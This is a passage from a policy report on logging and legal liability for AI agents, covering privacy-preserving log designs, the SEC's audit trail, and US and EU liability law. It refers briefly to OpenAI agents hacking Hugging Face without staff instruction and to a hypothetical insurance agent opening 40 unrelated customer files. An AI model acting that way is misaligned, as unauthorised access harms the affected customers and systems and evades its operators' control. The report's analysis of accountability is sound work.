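Exchanges and brokers report when an order is originated, passed to another firm, changed, cancelled or executed. Each firm uses its own order identifiers, so a central archive links these in a chain and gives the whole order a single identifier. The archive builds the trace afterwards from the firms' reports, whereas an agent trace usually depends on passing an identifier along during the run.

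Regulators still use an older system, electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades. It is close to a record of results, and it leaves out evidence that regulators need. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead others about demand. The cancelled orders never become trades, so regulators look for them in the CAT. CNA reports that investigators also use the CAT in insider trading cases, and that the SEC cited CAT data in a prosecution over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming). These examples show that the CAT is useful, but not how many cases would have failed without it.

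The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected.

| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025, $156 million in the budget for 2026 |

The overrun came mainly from volume. These figures imply an expected cost of about $3.80 per million records. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60, so the cost per record fell by more than half while the number of records rose tenfold. Automated trading produces many price quotes, and SEC staff calculate that the typical daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Agent logging could go over budget in the same way if the number of steps grows faster than the cost of recording each step falls.

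The SEC has since reduced the cost by relaxing requirements for search, storage and the speed of linking records. According to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), further changes in March 2026 cap the operators' spending and let them delete data older than three years. The budgets understate the full cost to the industry because they exclude what firms pay to prepare their reports. The SEC was still asking firms for that amount in April 2026.

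Personal data has been another source of conflict. The original plan included social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC first allowed the exchanges to leave these out in 2020, extended this to the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025, and made the changes permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still use the CAT to follow one customer's trades across brokers through a code, but they have to request the customer's identity separately. Opponents have also gone to court to challenge the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

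In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan for the CAT. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities and a financial trade group won the case. CAT LLC, which runs the CAT for the exchanges, then relied on its reserves. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) showed $119 million in reserve at the start of the year, projected expenses of $156 million and no revenue, which would have left the company $37 million short by the end of the year.

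The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). It splits the fees into equal thirds, paid by the exchanges and the self-regulatory body FINRA, by buyers' brokers, and by sellers' brokers. Opponents went to court again that month. Brokers have particular reason to object because they pay but have no vote on how the CAT is run. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the securities industry association SIFMA blames flaws in funding and governance for "significant cost overruns" and calls for the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget.

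The SEC (2026) proposed much the same on 20 November. It would take control of the CAT and pay its own costs with money from Congress, while firms would still report substantially the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says the SEC still considers the CAT necessary but thinks ownership by 29 organisations has made it hard to manage. The proposal is open for public comment and is not yet a rule. In a letter published that August, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

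### Where the comparison with agents fails

Share orders are much more uniform than an agent's steps. A security, a price, a quantity and a time are enough to describe almost any order. An agent might query a database, write an email or ask another agent to read a receipt, and an auditor may need the full text of each. The CAT's low cost per record is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a 20 KB agent record. The CAT also doesn't record why a trader cancelled an order, so it can't be used to estimate the cost or value of keeping an agent's reasoning.

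The SEC can require every US exchange and broker to report in the same format. Even with that power over a known group of firms, it needed 12 years to get the system fully running. No single regulator has such power over everyone who runs an agent, and one run may involve companies in several countries and industries. A voluntary group for sharing agent logs could start with fewer members and simpler records, but it could not force a reluctant vendor to join.

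People who lose money to spoofing often have no way of knowing it, so regulators have to look for the evidence themselves. The CAT is therefore an argument for step records mainly where victims cannot see the harm, as with the 40 opened files. It is a much weaker argument for recording every step of an agent whose mistakes its users would notice.

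## Privacy and confidentiality of agent logs

US regulators could remove customers' names and addresses from the Consolidated Audit Trail because they can follow trades without them. Personal details are harder to remove from an agent's log because they are often what the agent is working on. To check the €190 payment, for example, an investigator needs a photograph of something the claimant bought.

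### What the insurance log reveals

A full log of the insurance run could contain information about several groups.

| Whose information | Examples |
|---|---|
| The claimant | Name, address, policy, bank account, receipt and description of the theft |
| Staff | Who put the agent to work, which payments they approved and when |
| Third parties | The cashier named on the receipt, a flatmate mentioned in the claim, the 40 other customers |
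| The companies | Passwords, access tokens, the insurer's fraud rules, the vendor's instructions to its agent |

In the second version of the claim, a log that stores the database's replies would contain copies of the 40 files. Everyone with access to the log could then read files the agent should never have opened.

A log that copies a working access token gives its readers the same access as the agent. The token's serial number would be enough to show which token the agent used. Recorded reasoning can also contain trade secrets. For example, if an agent notes that an insurer pays claims below €2,000 without review, a dishonest reader could keep false claims under that amount.

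A joined trace reveals more than the separate logs. The vendor has a photograph of a receipt, the payment service has an account number and an amount, and the policy database has an address. The run identifier contains no personal information, but it makes these records easy to combine. Someone with all three can learn where the claimant lives, what she owned, that it was stolen and where she banks.

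The same thing can happen inside one company. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns about components that several activities share. If one language model handles claims, complaints and job applications, its log collects personal data from all three. The AEPD considers this more serious when an outside company runs the model.

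It also distinguishes risks from effects that are certain to occur. Someone might steal the log, but recording everything a person communicates affects that person's rights even if nobody does.

### Watching employees

If the claims manager approved every payment, 5,000 claims a year would produce about 23 timestamps per working day. They would show when she started work, how long she spent on each claim and when she took a break. An employer needs only one timestamp to find out who approved a disputed payment, but it could use all of them to rank its staff by speed.

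The AEPD accepts that companies may use traces to prevent abuse by employees, but warns of "hyper-surveillance" when records about users go beyond what privacy and security require. It suggests recording only essential information, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates for the records.

Sharif recommends logging a pseudonym or a role name for anyone who overrides an agent. A role name is a poor choice if three people at an insurer share the role, because the log cannot show which of them approved a payment. A pseudonym can identify the person if the insurer keeps a separate list matching pseudonyms to names and records every use of that list. An investigator then needs one extra step to find the name. A pseudonym gives a claims manager less protection from colleagues who know which shifts she works.

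### Erasure and append-only records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. An append-only log keeps every record, and removing a record from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one.

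Regulators have asked for both more monitoring of agents and less data. The ICO warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly and that complex systems can make it harder for people to exercise their rights. It also suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor and interpret agents' logs, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). These are early views, and Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO explicitly says its report is not guidance. The AEPD wants records of the information and services behind an agent's reasoning, but says systems must let people see, correct and erase their data.

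The closest European guidance on append-only records concerns blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many parties copy. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines advise against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. They also advise companies not to store personal data there if no technical solution can guarantee the right retention period. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejects the view that immutability overrides the GDPR as a misinterpretation.

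An insurer's log is a much easier case than a public blockchain because the insurer can delete records from its own servers. But it needs a way to do so without making the rest of the log useless as evidence.

Sharif proposes replacing an erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's place in the chain, its timestamp and its original hash. The next record still contains that hash, so an auditor can confirm that a record existed and that the insurer has not substituted a different one. But the auditor cannot tell whether the insurer had a good reason to erase it. If the insurer erased the 40 file reads and labelled them as GDPR deletions, the auditor would see 40 tombstones, which is suspicious but proves little. An outside party could approve each deletion beforehand.

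A tombstone keeps hashes of the erased content, and the EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data. Sharif's claim that a tombstone removes all personal data from the record is therefore doubtful.

### Ways to reduce what the log reveals

Companies can limit what a log reveals in several ways, and each leaves an investigator with different evidence.

| Method | €190 misreading | 40 unrelated files |
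|---|---|---|
| Metadata without content | Shows only that the vendor replied | Shows 41 reads, but not whose files |
| Redaction | Visible unless the filter removed the amount | Shows 41 reads, perhaps without customer numbers |
| Plain hashes | Checkable against a saved copy of the reply | Identifiable by hashing the customer list |
| Keyed hashes | Checkable with the key and a saved copy | Shows 41 different customers; the key identifies them |
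| Encryption with later key destruction | Visible until the insurer destroys the key | Visible until the insurer destroys the key |
| Tiered retention | Visible until the detailed records expire | Depends on how long customer numbers are kept |
| Sealed log | Visible once the claimant complains | Hidden unless something else opens the log |

The AEPD recommends that components shared by several activities log only metadata, such as the origin and type of each request, while each activity keeps the content in its own log. The insurer would still have the text it needed, but the company running the language model would have no copy to compare with it, so changes to the insurer's log would be harder to detect. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a record that an agent contacted a cancer clinic about customer 4417 reveals a lot without any message content. The EDPB says that event logs and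 transaction identifiers may be personal data if they help to identify someone.

**Redaction.** Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a recording tool that hashes the values an agent uses and keeps a redacted summary. It finds personal data and secrets by matching common patterns. This kind of filter should recognise most card numbers, but it could easily miss a sentence about a flatmate's divorce. If a filter catches 95% of sensitive items and each run contains ten, it will miss at least one in about 40% of runs (1 − 0.95^10), or roughly 2,000 of the insurer's 5,000 claims. The filter may also remove a figure that an investigator needs, and if the tool redacts before saving, nobody can recover that figure from the log.

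**Plain hashes.** When there are few enough possible inputs, anyone can recover the original from a plain hash by hashing each possibility until one matches. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values. Sharif's draft says a hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", and PromptQL, a software company, makes the same argument for using hashes to satisfy the right to erasure. This is true only in the sense that nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the hash. The times below assume 10 million attempts per second, which is modest for current hardware.

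| Hashed value | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or not approved | 2 | Almost none |
| Amount up to €10,000, in cents | About 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| Nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | 100 seconds |
| Password of 16 random letters and digits | 4.8 × 10^28 | About 150 trillion years |

An attacker could also save the billion results and use them to look up every customer in the log. Sharif's example includes a hash beginning `9f86d081`, the well-known hash of the word "test".

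Hashing protects a photograph much better than an identity number, because there are too many possible photographs to try. Someone who already has a copy can still confirm that the insurer received it. Hashing several details together also helps, but only if an attacker cannot guess the other details. If the rest of an email is a standard template, the attacker again has only the identity number to guess.

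**Keyed hashes** combine the identity number with a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot test guesses. Anyone who has the key can still try all billion numbers. The EDPB therefore advises keeping the key confidential and off the blockchain, and still regards the hash as personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* says the guidelines miss an opportunity to explain when hashing or encryption might make data anonymous, particularly after a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

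Keyed hashes are a good compromise for the 40 files. The same customer number always gives the same hash, so monitoring software can detect that one run opened 41 different customers' files without identifying the customers. The person with the key can then hash the customer list, find the 40 matches and warn those customers.

The insurer can prevent even this kind of matching by adding a new random value to each hash and storing that value elsewhere. The EDPB describes a more formal version called a cryptographic commitment. With a suitable scheme, once the company deletes the original data and the random value, nobody can use what remains in the log to identify anyone, and an investigator can't use it to learn what the record contained.

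**Encryption and key destruction.** The insurer encrypts each record with a separate key and destroys that key when it has to erase the record. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact. Keys for the insurer's 25,000 records a year would take up less than 1 MB. The chain has to use hashes of the encrypted text, because if it used hashes of the readable text, someone could still test guesses at the text against the hash after the insurer had destroyed the key.

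The insurer also has to destroy every backup of the key. The EDPB warns that even then, the data is unintelligible only until someone can break the encryption. The main problem for an investigator is that a company could destroy a key to hide its own mistake. An outside keyholder who records the reason for each destruction would make this harder. Separate keys for different fields would let the insurer erase the claimant's details while keeping the name of the person who approved her payment.

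The AEPD recommends different deletion dates for different categories of data. A company might delete messages after 30 days but keep times and tool names for longer. Storage is cheap, so the main benefit of deleting messages early is privacy, but it can also make incidents harder to investigate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had set up an earlier relay on 26 May. A 30-day limit would have deleted that day's messages by 25 June, more than two weeks before the attack, making it much harder for an investigator to check whether the two episodes were connected.

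The insurer could seal the full log so that opening it requires a second key from an outside party. Fewer people would read the log, but nobody could routinely search it for unreported harm. The insurer could leave keyed hashes of customer numbers outside the seal, so that finding 41 different values in one run would be a reason to open the log.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Deletion dates and seals also depend on what courts allow. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their work to train ChatGPT, and want users' conversations as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI preserve all the conversations, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had requested deletion and that many privacy laws called for it, and did not say it would preserve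 those chats without an order.

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court refused a few days later to reconsider or narrow the order.

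The duty lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed to by the parties, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were.

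In a separate dispute, the publishers sought 20 million anonymised conversations from OpenAI. These dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). OpenAI offered to search them and produce only some, but the magistrate judge rejected this. She found that removing identifying details and restricting use of the data by court order addressed the privacy concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A district judge upheld her decision in January, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

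The publishers later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. OpenAI denies violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, so the logs evidently matter to its defence as well as to the publishers' case. The court had not ruled on the main copyright claims by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

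The case shows that a lawsuit may prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data, though it concerns chats rather than agents, and a court elsewhere might give privacy law more weight. A judge who can suspend deletion could probably also forbid a company from destroying its encryption keys, or order it to open a sealed log. But the preservation order did not require OpenAI to create new records, so data that a company never collects, or deletes before a dispute begins, is much safer from such demands.

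### Privacy when only results count

Outcome-based accountability has a privacy advantage because a company can collect less data in advance. In the earlier example, the insurer handles 5,000 claims a year and ten underpaid customers complain. A full log would store detailed traces of 4,990 claims that nobody disputes. Without that log, the insurer would have less data to lose in a breach or hand over to a court.

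The person who complains may have to reveal more, though. The claimant might submit a bank statement to prove the underpayment, and it would also show her rent and other spending. A signed record from the payment service would prove the amount without the statement. Logs help less when the harm is personal. If a leaked file had made her ill, she would probably need medical evidence whatever the insurer had logged.

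Judging the result does little to protect the 40 customers whose files the agent opened. Even if they asked how their data had been used, the insurer couldn't tell them about access that no system recorded. A short access log with the time, the run identifier and a keyed hash of each customer number would be enough to find and warn them, without copying their files.

Preventing the access would protect them better. Burges Salmon's *ICO Tech Futures report*, a law firm's summary, advises restricting agents to the data they need for their tasks. That restriction would also keep the 40 files out of the log.

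## Legal rules on records and on results

Few laws require a company to record what its AI agent does, and the best-known, the EU's AI Act, probably does not apply to the insurer in the example. Rules that hold a company responsible for results are older and cover more cases, but most of them still require a court to examine the company's conduct or its product.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not mention agents. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. An annex lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications, scoring credit and deciding who receives public healthcare benefits.

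Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", which is too broad. The article gives insurance pricing as an example, but the only insurance uses listed in the Act's high-risk annex are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that settles household claims is not covered.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to serve three purposes:

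- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the developer monitor the system after releasing it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Act requires a record of events relevant to these purposes, but not of every step. The level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's use, and developers mostly choose which fields to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

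How much of an agent's run this duty covers is debatable. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to price a health insurance policy. A log containing only the final price would not show whether the agent had opened other patients' records, so it would serve the first purpose badly. A log of all 60 steps would probably be enough, but the Act doesn't specify how much could be left out. No court has ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

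Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial firms can keep these logs with the records they already hold for their regulators. If the only log is on the developer's servers, Article 26 does not require the deployer to obtain a copy.

The Act partly addresses systems that combine several tools. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its components, tools or services. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the Act, which could include a supplier's logs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are mostly exempt.

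The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for settling disputes. Someone who questions her health premium when it comes up for renewal a year later may find that both companies have lawfully deleted the log. The minimum better suits the Act's purposes, which concern monitoring the system rather than compensating anyone.

Article 12 also does not require a tamper-evident log. Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner can alter it unnoticed. The author, who is building a tool for signing logs, makes too strong a claim, because a court can compare an ordinary business record with other evidence, such as a bank's record of a payment. The argument is more persuasive for file reads or internal approvals, which other companies may have no record of.

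These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, although Help Net Security says the higher limit applies to everyone.

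The delay gives standards bodies more time to finish two drafts that Help Net Security listed as unfinished in spring 2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, while the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers logging by AI systems. If the European Commission endorsed the finished European standard, companies that followed it could presume that they met the legal requirements it covered. Until then, developers have to decide for themselves what an adequate log contains.

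### Financial rules and voluntary guidance

An insurer outside the AI Act's high-risk list may still have to keep logs under computer security rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, with exemptions for some of the smallest. Its supporting rules require firms to synchronise their clocks and to decide which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect them from tampering.

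DORA requires the insurer to log events including those related to access control, so it is the most likely source of a duty to record which customer files an agent opened. It still gives the insurer some discretion over the level of detail. DORA also requires a register of contracts with technology suppliers. Contracts for services that support important functions must let the insurer and its regulators inspect the supplier.

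The Consumer Duty set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority focuses on results. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers receive. A British insurer that discovered one misread receipt would probably have to check whether other customers had lost money too. This partly makes up for the fact that customers who don't notice a loss never claim. A log would make the check much easier, but the duty does not prescribe one.

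Singapore's framework for agentic AI, by contrast, is voluntary, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself. Besides its advice on logging, it suggests that companies agree who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside suppliers. A court or regulator could still use the framework to help decide what a careful company would have done.

### Proposed record duties in the United States

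Several bills in the US Congress would require records more directly. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It concerns agents that people authorise to use large online platforms for them, for example to change their account settings. Warner's office calls these "custodial user agents" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

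Companies that offer such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says the agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do for the user and give the user access to those records. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June draft would also bar an agent from handing its authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. This consent requirement would produce evidence of delegation, which ordinary logs often lack.

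Giving the record to the user makes sense when the user is the likely victim. It would not help the 40 customers whose files the insurer's agent opened, because the agent was not working for them.

A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler focuses on identifying AI agents. It would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year to write security standards for agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gottheimer wants companies to be able to find the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

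### A chatbot's promise and the defence of autonomy

The best-known decision on a company's liability for what its AI system told a customer involved a small sum. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

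In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The legal claim against Air Canada was negligent misrepresentation, although people often cite the case as an example of liability for results. The tribunal had to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It inferred this fairly easily from the chatbot's wrong answer, without examining the chatbot's design or testing.

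Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so no log was necessary either. A customer has nothing similar to save when an agent works out of sight. The decision does not bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same conclusion.

Existing US law already applies to the actions of AI agents. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential legal summary that treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every state, software can also bind a company to a contract that no person has reviewed.

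A California statute, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes one defense but does not make the defendant automatically liable. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party. Those arguments often depend on what happened during the run, so the log is still relevant. For example, a developer that says the deployer's instructions caused the harm needs a record of those instructions.

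### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

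A court applying the directive therefore judges the product rather than the company's conduct. Harm alone does not make the company liable, so the directive is less strict than a rule that imposes liability for every bad result.

Proving a defect in an AI agent may require evidence that only the developer has. Suppose a woman asks a personal agent to free some space on her computer, and it deletes her family photographs. The directive gives her a way to obtain the record:

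1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The developer may try to rebut the presumption.

The duty applies to both sides, so the developer can also ask the court to make her disclose evidence, such as her instructions to the agent.

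A court must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. One such breach, according to the directive's preamble, is a product lacking the logging functions that the law requires. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a court could therefore have to presume that a high-risk system is defective if it cannot keep a log.

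Finally, when a product's technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it if the victim shows that it is likely.

None of this requires the developer of an ordinary agent to keep a log. A developer that never recorded the run has no log "at its disposal" and arguably has not failed to disclose anything. But without a log, it may have trouble rebutting a presumption that arises on other grounds.

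Whether this makes a log worth keeping depends on how readily courts presume defects. Suppose the developer faces 100 claims a year for €3,000 each. The agent was at fault in 60 of them, and in the other 40 the user had told it to delete the files. If logs show who was at fault in each case, the developer pays €180,000 a year.

| Share of claims in which courts presume a defect | Developer pays without logs |
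|---|---|
| 100% | €300,000 |
| 60% | €180,000 |
| 50% | €150,000 |

Above 60%, the developer saves money by keeping logs, before counting the cost of the logs. Below that, it does better without logs, because some people with good claims then cannot prove them. The directive gives developers a strong incentive to keep records only if courts are willing to use its presumptions.

The time limits for suing add to the incentive to keep logs. A victim usually has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A developer that deletes its logs after the six months required by the AI Act may lack the evidence to defend itself against a later claim.

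However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. It does not compensate for purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, so neither the €1,710 underpayment nor the 40 opened files would qualify.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such cases by adding disclosure duties and presumptions to national claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

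EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. One private party generally cannot enforce a directive directly against another, so in a country that missed the deadline, the woman with the lost photographs might have to rely on older national rules. The courts would still have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

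### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a difficulty in the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised. This is hard to show here because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

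The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". His comparison shows how serious the acts were, but not what anyone at the company knew. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) charge under current law.

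The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents hacked a system could say it did not know they were capable of it. His argument is stronger for civil negligence suits than for criminal charges, since knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that they are hacking a particular system.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the act would set separate rules for companies that run agents and companies that develop them.

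| | Who would be liable | Evidence likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Those that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Permissions, earlier alerts, staff decisions |
| Developers | Those that knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place | Test results, known incidents, safeguards |

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley compares the bill's liability rules to the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill is less strict than that, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable even if its agent caused a great deal of damage, and an operator would be liable only for recklessness.

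It is less clear whose recklessness counts. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which would be hard to prove about software. Hawley himself faults users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which is easier to apply. A court following his version would give more weight to staff messages than to the agent's recorded reasoning.

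The two standards also create different incentives to read logs. A company that reads its logs may learn that its agents attempt break-ins, and prosecutors can use the logs to prove what it knew. If only actual knowledge mattered, a company might prefer not to read them. The phrase "had reason to know" weakens developers' incentive to leave logs unread, because alerts that nobody read could still count against them. The logs could also help a developer show that its safeguards were reasonable.

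According to MeriTalk, the bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop hacking offences by developers and operators. Murphy says executives could face prison.

The bill is at an early stage. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it, but Hawley's 1 October release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes".

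Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to apply to any technology. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that participants at a congressional panel in October also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent committed an unlawful act. According to its summary, the bill requires some fault by the developer, which partly addresses this concern, but "had reason to know" is a low standard for a criminal offence.

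The panel raised a harder problem about open models that several parties have modified. If one company releases a model, another removes its safeguards and a third runs it, each can say the damage depended on someone else. A log of the run would not show who removed the safeguards, so an investigator would need a history of the model's versions to find out.

The meaning of "reasonable safeguards" is also uncertain. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court could hardly require a person to approve every step, so it would have to decide how reliable an automated monitor needs to be, and there is little evidence on how many violations such monitors miss.

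The bill also faces political opposition. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and Krishnan says the White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

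### Contracts between developers and deployers

A contract clause that makes the business customer "solely responsible", like the one Dickinson Wright describes, may stop the customer from recovering its losses from the provider. It does not stop an outside victim from suing the provider, because a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it.

Developers often cap their liability as well. Suppose the vendor charges the insurer €0.50 for each of 5,000 receipts a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, or €2,500. Its agent then misreads 100 receipts for €190 as €1,900 each, and the insurer cannot recover the overpayments from its customers. The insurer loses €171,000. Even with a perfect trace, it can recover at most €2,500 from the vendor unless it could negotiate a higher cap.

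Without a cap, the same log could be worth up to €171,000. A company that negotiates only over access to logs, or only over liability, may get little benefit.

Lawmakers have considered limits on such terms. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on developer liability and deployer liability, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". Warner's draft would give providers of user agents duties that no contract could waive. The EU directive already bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

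Courts may also look past how the companies have divided their roles. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that an AI hiring vendor had discriminated against him. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court let him proceed on the theory that the vendor was liable as the employer's agent. The ruling does not establish that the vendor discriminated.

### Applying the rules to the insurance claim

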